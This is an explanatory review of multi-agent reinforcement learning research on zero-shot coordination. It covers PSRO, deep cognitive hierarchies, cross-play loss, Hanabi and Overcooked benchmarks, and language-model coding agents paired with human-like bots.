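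The cat and dog game shows how the steps fit together. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, revealing the animal loses 3 and ending the game earns 1. In the first round, Bob trains against a random Alice. He can't infer the animal from the light, so he learns to end the game when he sees only the light and to guess correctly when he sees the animal. Alice trains against a random Bob and learns to end the game, because on average using the light earns only a third of a point and revealing the animal loses 2.7.

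In the second round, Alice trains against a mixture of the random Bob and the Bob from round one. The light earns at most 1 point with either. Revealing the animal earns 7 with the trained Bob, so it is her best response if he makes up more than 38% of the mixture. From then on she reveals the animal, Bob guesses what he sees, and no private code forms. The same thing happens in every run, so the loss is 0.

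### Independent learning as a special case

PSRO includes several older methods as special cases, which differ only in the weights they give to the other player's policies. Suppose the other player has K stored policies and one that is still learning.

| Method | Weight on the stored policies | Weight on the policy still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 1 on the newest, 0 on the rest | 0 |
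| Fictitious play | 1/K on each | 0 |
| Double oracle (two players) | a Nash equilibrium of the table | 0 |

An independent learner therefore trains only against its partner's latest policy. It can earn the full reward with a private code that works with that policy, even if the code would fail with every earlier policy.

Training against a mixture lowers the average score Alice gets from such codes. Suppose half of the stored Bobs read the light one way and half the other, and all of them guess correctly when they see the animal. If the mixture gives the first group a total weight of q, using that group's code earns Alice an average of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 points. Revealing the animal earns 7 with any of these Bobs, so the code is better only when q is above 0.85, as it is for an independent learner, whose q is 1.

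### Meta-strategy solvers and the minimum probability

A meta-strategy solver is the procedure that turns the table into weights. Lanctot and colleagues tried three. Regret matching favours policies that would have earned more than the current mixture, and Hedge favours those with the highest accumulated returns. The third, projected replicator dynamics, was new. For two players it changes the probability xₖ of player 1's policy k at the rate

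xₖ · [(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy],

where A is the table of player 1's returns, x is player 1's meta-strategy and y is player 2's. The first term in the brackets is policy k's mean return against y, and the second is the mean return of player 1's whole mixture. Policies that do better than the mixture gain weight.

All three solvers optimise for high returns rather than variety. In a shared-reward game, both players can earn more by concentrating on the same code, which would push q back towards 1. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a probability of at least γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies, including the random starting one, and γ is a chosen number between 0 and 1.

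In the example, this minimum can change which choice is better. With γ = 0.4, the Bobs who use the other code keep a total weight of at least 0.2, so q cannot exceed 0.8. The code then earns at most 6 points, and revealing the animal is better. With γ = 0.1, q can reach 0.95, and the code can earn 9. In two-player Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while γ = 0.1 worked best against a fixed opponent.

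The minimum also keeps old policies in use. Without it, an equilibrium of the table may give most policies no weight. New policies would then overfit to that equilibrium, or never practise situations it does not reach.

However, training against a mixture gives no basis for choosing between identical options. In the lever game, each of the nine better levers earns 0.1 on average against a random partner and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so the first trained policy pulls one of the nine at random. The 0.9 lever is never the best choice for later policies either, because only the random policy ever pulls it. Separate runs therefore settle on different levers, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* concludes that methods of this kind must fail in this game.

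### Training all levels at once

PSRO is slow because it trains one round after another, and each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore designed a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). The name comes from a model of human behaviour in which players at each level respond to a mixture of players at lower levels.

DCH fixes the number of levels, K, in advance. Level 0 plays at random. With n players, nK processes run in parallel, each training one player's policy at one level. A process draws the other players' policies from its own and lower levels, and updates its meta-strategy from sampled episodes instead of a full table. It periodically saves its policy and meta-strategy to a shared disk and loads the latest copies of the others. These copies are slightly out of date, so DCH only approximates PSRO.

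PSRO's table has Kⁿ entries. In DCH, each of the nK processes stores nK policies and n meta-strategies with up to K entries each, so the total is at most nK · (nK + nK) = 2n²K². With ten levels and four players, DCH stores at most 3,200 items, while PSRO's table has 10,000 entries. With two players, the figures are 800 and 100, and many of DCH's items are whole neural networks instead of single numbers. DCH therefore saved no storage in the two-player grid games, where its advantage was speed.

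### The 2017 results

Lanctot and colleagues tested DCH with ten levels on the same five maps they used for independent learners. They tested PSRO itself only in Leduc poker. The changes below are relative to independent learners, and the second-to-last column is calculated from the means.

| Map | With training partners | Change | With strangers | Change | Loss from the means | Published loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
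| Laser tag, small2 | 28.20 | −2.24 | 26.63 | +6.60 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 27.00 | +3.94 | 23.45 | +14.39 | 0.131 | 0.082 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 18.72 | −1.43 | 15.90 | +10.19 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Gathering, field | 139.70 | −7.64 | 138.74 | −8.15 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Pathfind, merge | 90.15 | −18.58 | 91.49 | −14.83 | −0.015 | below 0 |

The scores with strangers are the strongest evidence for the method. They rose by a third on small2 and to more than 2.5 times their former level on small3 and small4. A lower loss is weaker evidence, because mixing policies can reduce the loss without improving play. Suppose both agents drew their policies at random from a large pool of independently trained ones. Even when training partners played each other, the two policies they drew would usually not have trained together. The loss on small4 would then be close to 0, but agents would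 earn only about 5.7 points with any partner.

DCH lowered scores with training partners by about 7% on small2 and small4 but raised the score on small3. In gathering and pathfind, where independent learners had almost no loss to remove, DCH agents scored 6% and 14% lower with strangers than independent learners did, even though pathfind has the lowest loss in the table. One possible reason is that DCH agents sometimes draw a weak policy. With γ = 0.4 and ten levels, at least 7% of episodes would include a player moving at random, and in pathfind neither player scores until both arrive.

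### Percentage points and misprints

The paper reports a "JPC reduction" of 28.7% on small2, 54.3% on small3 and 56.7% on small4. These figures are percentage-point differences. On small2, for example, the loss fell from 34.2% to 5.5%, a relative reduction of 84%. The relative reduction on small4 was 79%.

For small3, the published means give DCH a loss of 0.131, not 0.082. They give independent learners a loss of 0.607, so DCH reduces the loss by 47.6 percentage points, or 78%. Lanctot and colleagues note that the reduction grows with map size, which is true in percentage points. But larger maps had more loss to remove, and DCH removed about the same share on all three maps.

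Two smaller figures also don't match the published losses. One reduction on small3 should be 35.5 points instead of 36.5, and one on small4 should be 47.1 instead of 44. None of these errors changes the main result.

### How much the mixture and the levels matter

Lanctot and colleagues also tested agents that always used their level-10 policy instead of drawing from the mixture.

| Map | Loss with the full mixture | Loss with the level-10 policy alone |
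|---|---|---|
| small2 | 0.055 | 0.147 |
| small3 | 0.082 (0.131 from the means) | 0.27 |
| small4 | 0.150 | 0.118 |

They conclude that the meta-strategy is important during play. This holds on small2 and small3, but on small4 the single policy had the lower loss, by 0.032, which could be chance. On every map, the level-10 policy alone had less than half the loss of independent learners, so most of the benefit came from how the agents trained rather than from mixing policies during play. They report no mean returns for these tests, so it is unclear which version scored higher with partners it had not trained with.

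On small4, the loss was 0.246 with three levels, 0.156 with five and 0.150 with ten. Five levels therefore gave nearly all the benefit of ten with half as many processes.

### Limits of the 2017 test

The paper does not report the number of DCH runs, their matrices, or error bars. Even with five runs, the interval for the independent learners' loss on small2 was wide. The gains on small3 and small4 are probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact losses are uncertain.

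The comparison also gave DCH more computation, since ten levels and two players require 20 training processes, while independent learning trains two agents. Longer training might not help independent learners play with unfamiliar partners, since it could just as well reinforce their habits, but the experiment did not test this. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) compared its method with independent PPO more fairly by giving both the same amount of interaction with the game, though its method still took about twice as long to train.

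All the improvement came from one game, laser tag, in which more tags can result from better aim or worse dodging. The unfamiliar partners were also DCH agents that had learned from the same kind of hierarchy, starting from the same random policy, so they may have shared habits that other partners would lack.

### Hierarchies in Hanabi

Hanabi is a harder test because players need to exchange hidden information. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* trained a cognitive hierarchy one level at a time, with three seeds. After five levels and several days of training, agents scored 7.22 with copies of themselves and 2.04 with agents from other runs. The paper also trained two populations of four agents, in which each agent played with all the others in its population. Agents scored 23.45 within their own population and 20.07 with the other one, a loss of 0.14. The loss was this small largely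 because agents seldom gave colour hints, which the two populations used differently.

In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) borrowed DCH's idea of training all levels at once. In their simplest version, each level trains only with the level directly below it. They compared simultaneous training with training one level at a time, using five levels and five seeds.

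| Training | Level 5 with its own run's level 4 | Level 5 with another run's level 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 22.77 | 17.04 | 0.25 |
| All levels at once | 23.47 | 23.16 | 0.01 |

The usual self-play and cross-play scores would not have shown this difference, because neither pairs the level-5 agent with its training partner, the level-4 agent. The loss appears only when that partner is replaced. When the levels were trained one at a time, level-5 agents scored 16.97 with copies of themselves and 17.17 with level-5 agents from other runs, which suggests no loss.

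Cui and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the exact habits of a frozen partner, but a partner that is still learning keeps changing, so the agent meets more situations and can infer less from any single action. This supports LeRoy and Kolb's suggestion that changing partners protect against over-specialisation. Unlike independent learners, however, neighbouring levels in the hierarchy cannot settle on a code together, because level 4, for example, learns from level 3 and never adapts to level 5.

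These results also raise doubts about how much the mixture itself contributed in 2017, since DCH combined it with simultaneous training. When Cui and colleagues trained each level against a mixture of all lower levels, agents scored 21.42 with strangers, slightly less than the 22.14 they scored when training only with the level below. The mixture's weights were fixed and favoured the weak lower levels, so a solver that learned the weights might have done better. Mixing did help when it was added to the simpler hierarchy, where an additional agent trained against all levels, but mostly the highest two, scored 23.29 with strangers.

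Even so, agents from the mixture hierarchy scored only 14 to 15 with three bots trained in other ways.

### Later pools and hierarchies

Fictitious co-play is a simpler descendant of these ideas. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes it as training one agent to respond to a population of self-play agents saved at different stages of their learning. In the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, agents trained this way scored lower with strangers than the coding agents did, but their scores varied less than those of ordinary self-play agents. Chirra and colleagues report standard deviations with strangers of 25 to 47 points for fictitious co-play and 61 to 124 for ordinary self-play.

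Training with a pool of partners can prepare an agent only for the kinds of variety in that pool. *PopGen* (2026) tested Overcooked agents with partners who did only part of the work. When the partner already collected and served the soup, an agent trained with the paper's own method switched to filling the pot, adding about five onions per episode. Agents trained by fictitious co-play did not switch from serving and did little with this partner.

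Other recent hierarchies include partners that adapt. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues start with agents that each follow one fixed convention, then train agents that can follow several but not all of them. The final agent trains with both kinds. *NestRL* (2026) similarly uses nested levels to prepare robots for human partners who adapt. It cites a 2022 proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, so some assumption about the partners is unavoidable.

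### Later tests of PSRO

Research on PSRO itself has concentrated on how close its policies come to an equilibrium. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, found that PSRO came closer than independent learners in three games with continuous movement. But PSRO needed many training episodes. In Leduc poker, it used two million over 100 rounds, with 10,000 per player in each round. Sharing episodes between the players halved that total with little loss of accuracy. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise compared meta-strategy solvers by exploitability, in 18 games.

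Outside two-player zero-sum games, an agent close to an equilibrium can still do badly when it plays agents it did not train with, and *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's guarantees do not hold there either. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) adapts PSRO to these games by drawing the players' policies jointly, which lets the players coordinate. Agents that did not train together have no such joint draw, so this version could make agents depend more on their training partners.

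*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PSRO agents against opponents they had not trained with, and the agents did badly. In rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 rounds, they lost to 43 hand-written programs by an average of 109 points, and by 423 to the program they did worst against. Choosing moves at random would have averaged 0 against each program. When a language model wrote the best responses as code instead, the main versions won by an average of 50 to 160 points. The model's training data probably included strategies for this game, so part of its advantage may have come from information about how such opponents tend to play.

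## From partners trained the same way to other partners

Because joint policy correlation changes only the random seed, a low loss shows that the runs of one method are compatible with each other. It does not show how the agents would do with partners that somebody else built, or with people. Researchers have tested this with partners that differ more and more from the agents' own training partners:

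| The partner comes from | What changes | What a new failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Another run | The seed | Separate runs learn behaviour that doesn't fit together |
| Another implementation | Also the programming details and settings | Agents relied on details that the method's description leaves open |
| Another method | Also the learning algorithm | Agents relied on habits peculiar to their method |
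| Human players | Everything, including past experience of the game | Agents don't share human conventions or can't cope with human mistakes |

### Other implementations of the same method

Two teams that program the same method from its published description will make different choices about details it leaves out. Wolski and colleagues used the card game Yokai to test whether such choices matter for Other-Play, which trains agents with relabelled partners. They combined Other-Play with independent PPO and tried three network types, two of them with memory, and two entropy coefficients. They then varied smaller details, such as how to set the initial weights, whether the learning rate falls during training, and how strictly to limit the size of each update.

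Eleven of the resulting 22 implementations, each run eight times, passed the threshold for competent play, and all 11 used networks with memory. Their agents averaged 4.89 points with agents from other runs of the same implementation and 4.85 with agents from other implementations. Wolski and colleagues conclude that the gap is not meaningful and that testing across runs is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding test across implementations.

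The 95% interval for the first score extends about 0.28 points on either side, so the study could have missed a gap of up to about a third of a point, or 7% of the score. The agents scored lower with partners from other runs than with their training partners, so the two scores don't mean that they cooperated fully with everyone. The study found no further difference when the partners' implementation also changed.

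Wolski and colleagues point out that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one method. Removing the weak implementations also made the test easier than real use, where an agent may well meet a partner whose programmers made poor choices. The implementations differed only in details of PPO and its networks, but separate teams might also interpret Other-Play differently, for example by giving it different lists of symmetries. The result may not extend to ordinary PPO, since in Hanabi the entropy coefficient alone determined whether agents developed private conventions or almost none.

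### Other methods

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, define a cross-method score. For a method α it is

J(α) = mean of V(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where πᵢ is an agent trained with α, πⱼ is an agent trained with any other method in the test pool, and V is their expected return together. Their pool held 128 agents for two-player Hanabi from nine methods, and every pairing played 2,500 games.

Three of the methods are not designed to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. They are independent Q-learning, value decomposition networks (VDN), which estimate the team's return by adding one estimate per player, and the simplified action decoder (SAD), which gives agents extra information about their partner's actions during training. Lucas and Allen also report a one-sided score, for which they pair agents from the other six methods only with agents from these three.

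The paper's own method, Any-Play, gives one player a random number at the start of each game and rewards that player for using a recognisably different style for each number. The other player learns to recognise the style and play well with it. Only this second player takes part in the tests.

| Method | Training partners | Other runs | Other methods | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
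| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD, card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD, Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD, card prediction, Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD, Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD, card prediction, Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Off-belief learning has a loss of 0 between runs but the worst scores when paired with other methods. Lucas and Allen suggest that its runs all arrive at the same policy, but that nothing makes this policy work with agents that play differently.

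Across the nine methods, the correlation between the score with other runs and the score with other methods is only 0.24. Without off-belief learning, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.95. The score with other runs therefore predicted the score with other methods well for eight methods, but very poorly for off-belief learning. The eight methods are also similar to one another. Because 98 of the 128 agents used SAD, many of the "other methods" an agent was paired with were variations on its own.

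*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* repeated the one-sided test with 40 partners from four ordinary methods. Off-belief learning again did well with other runs (23.80) and badly with the 40 partners (3.80). Other-Play scored 13.48 with these partners and 5.8 in Lucas and Allen's test, but the figures are not comparable because the tests used different partners and different Other-Play agents.

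### How the choice of partners decides the result

An agent's average score across partners depends on which partners are included. In Hanabi, the Other-Play agents that scored 22.8 with a rank-hint agent and 4.1 with a colour-hint agent would average 19.1 if four fifths of their test partners used rank hints and the rest used colour hints, but 7.8 if the proportions were reversed. Lucas and Allen warn that a pool full of agents designed for unfamiliar partners may favour methods of that kind, which is why they added the one-sided score. But that score is also biased, because it counts only partners with strong private conventions.

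*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generates test partners instead of using existing agents. It trains each partner on the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, such as picking up a plate, so that partners develop different preferences but still try to finish the task. It also trains an approximate best response to each partner, then selects partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, because two partners that behave differently may still have the same best response.

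The score for an agent π with partner p is

J(π, p) / J(BR(p), p),

where J is the expected return and BR(p) is the best response to p. An agent that earns 80 points where the best response earns 100 scores 0.8, and so does one that earns 16 where the best response earns 20. A weak partner therefore doesn't make the agent look bad.

The ratio can be computed from the JPC matrix if the two agents in a run are best responses to each other. The diagonal entry in the column for that run's player 2 is then the most that any partner can earn with it, so dividing the other entries in the column by the diagonal entry gives the ratio for partners from other runs.

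In the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their results with people and with three kinds of artificial partner. With people, HSP, which trains with partners that have hidden preferences, came first, and COLE, which focuses on partners it cooperates with poorly, came fourth. With self-play agents, they swapped places. The ranking with generated partners matched the ranking with people. In a second kitchen, those two rankings differed only in the order of second and third place. Results for five methods in two kitchens are limited evidence that generated partners can stand in for people, but they do show that testing with self-play partners can produce the wrong ranking.

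The best response is hard to find in practice. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, uses the same ratio and estimates best responses by training a PPO agent against each partner. Agents that had trained with many partners sometimes earned more than the estimated best response, so the estimate was too low and the ratio too high. *JaxAHT* therefore raised each estimate to the highest return that any agent had reached with that partner. Even an exact best response can be an unfair standard, because it is already adapted to its partner's habits at the first move, while a newcomer has to learn them during play.

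### Human-like partners in Hanabi

Tests with people are expensive and difficult to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead built bots that imitate human Hanabi players. They used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Players there combine and adapt the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies and hint meanings.

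They first trained a network to predict the human player's next move. Networks that only imitate people break down in situations the data do not cover, and in three-player games these scored zero at least 66% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training them with PPO in self-play, minimising

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(π_human ‖ π_bot),

where L is the usual PPO loss, π_human is the imitating network, and λ sets how strongly to penalise the bot for departing from it. After this, the three-player bots scored zero in less than 0.4% of games.

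The finished two-player bots chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time in games they had not seen, slightly less often than the networks trained only to imitate. They also gave hints about as often as people do. Neither check had the bots play with people, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation and leave for future work. The bots also represent one community with shared written conventions, and beginners may play quite differently.

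To stop researchers from training on the test, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the bots and most of the data private. They published 3,079 games, and each registered entry gets a single evaluation of 1,000 games through an online service. These are mean scores with the bots, with medians in brackets:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Best response to an imitating network | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
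| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Imitation followed by PPO | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| The human-like bots themselves | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

(The methods that imitate people learned only from the published games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, played 100 games instead of 1,000.)

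Off-belief learning ranked first with two players, although it used no human data. It had scored 1.0 with Lucas and Allen's ordinary agents, so it can look like the best or the worst method depending on the partners. This is probably because off-belief agents rely mainly on what a hint literally reveals. That works tolerably with people, whose hints usually make literal sense, but not with agents whose hints have private meanings.

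Other-Play's two-player median is 19 but its mean is only 13.91, which suggests that most games went well and perhaps three in ten ended with a score of zero.

People may dislike a partner that scores well. Lucas and Allen describe an experiment by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues in which people played Hanabi with an agent that scored very well when paired with agents from other training runs. The players reacted strongly against it and preferred an AI partner that had not been optimised for that score.

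### Coding agents with other models and human conventions

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues also tested their coding agents, language models that write policies as programs, by pairing programs from different models. In every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai they tried, these pairs scored higher than any earlier method had scored when its own separate runs were paired. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair, but some other combinations did noticeably worse than each model did with its own training partners. Different models learn from much of the same text, so pairing them is a milder test than it may seem.

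In two-player Hanabi, the partners were the human-like bots from the 2025 challenge and a bot called Will-Hanabi, which hobbyists programmed to follow the H-group conventions. Will-Hanabi was set to the first and simplest level of those conventions, and some coding agents received a written description of that level.

| Agents | Other runs | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, low entropy | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
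| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning with PPO, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of PPO and GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

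Even without the description, the coding agents did far better with Will-Hanabi than the trained networks did. They probably knew some of the conventions already, since the four main models scored 83% to 89% on a test of recalling them. With the description, Claude Fable 5.1 came within a point of the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself.

The description helped much less with the human-like bots, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a point lower with it than without it. This may be because people on hanab.live mix simple and advanced conventions, so an agent that sticks to the first level misreads some of their hints.

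The hybrid agents did best with both kinds of bot. Chirra and colleagues trained them with high-entropy PPO but added a penalty whenever a network gave low probability to the move that a program written by a coding agent would have made. The program steered the network towards human conventions, and the network learned to use them well over billions of steps of play. Chirra and colleagues warn against reading these results with bots as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people.

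### Is compatibility between runs necessary?

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that if agents from separate runs of a method fail with each other, they are unlikely to succeed with agents produced by a different process, let alone with people. It therefore recommends the score between runs as an easy first test. Chirra and colleagues go further and call a high score between runs necessary, but not sufficient, for cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

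Their own results show that it is not sufficient. High-entropy PPO and the hybrid use the same learning algorithm and score almost the same between runs (24.43 and 24.14). Yet the hybrid scores 10 points more with the human-like bots and about 18 more with Will-Hanabi.

An agent must be able to work with agents from other runs of its own method if it has to work with every competent partner, because those agents are among them. This isn't necessary if it only has to work with people, or with machines whose behavior never changes.

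Suppose the matching game lasts ten rounds, with 10 points for each match, and each player sees the other's past choices. An agent trains with some partners who always choose A and others who always choose B. Its best strategy is to guess in the first round and then copy its partner's last choice, which earns 95 points on average. Suppose also that half of the runs learn to open with A and half with B. Two agents with the same opening match in every round, while two with different openings both switch after every round and never match. Agents from separate runs therefore average 50 points together, although each averages 95 with its training partners.

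Having an agent switch only half of the time after failing to match fixes this, because one player will then often stay while the other moves. Agents from separate runs then average about 90 points. However, the agent takes longer to settle with a partner who never changes, so its score there also falls to about 90. Training only with fixed partners would therefore favour the version that fails with its own copies.

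*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024) points out that some learning methods come with a theoretical guarantee that they will do well against a given class of partners, but that this class generally excludes the learner itself and other agents that adapt.

In the Hanabi tables, no method with scores for both kinds of partner did badly with other runs of the same method but well with other methods. Some agents scored higher with other methods, but they still did badly with both. In Lucas and Allen's tests, SAD scored 4.5 with other runs and 7.3 with other methods, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* reports 3.96 and 7.68 for ordinary self-play.

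One reason may be that agents trained with many partners often do not adapt much. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* tested this in a 16-round signalling game, where the receiver could work out an unfamiliar sender's code from the answer revealed after each round. As the number of training partners grew, a single network trained with all of them tended to learn one compromise policy. Such agents do not keep adjusting to each other's changes as the copying agents do.

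The most likely counterexamples are agents trained as best responses to human play, such as the one that scored 19.41 with the human-like bots. These agents have learned to accommodate partners who behave like people, and a copy from another run may not. Pairing agents from different runs would directly test whether a method can produce agents that fail with each other but still work well with people.
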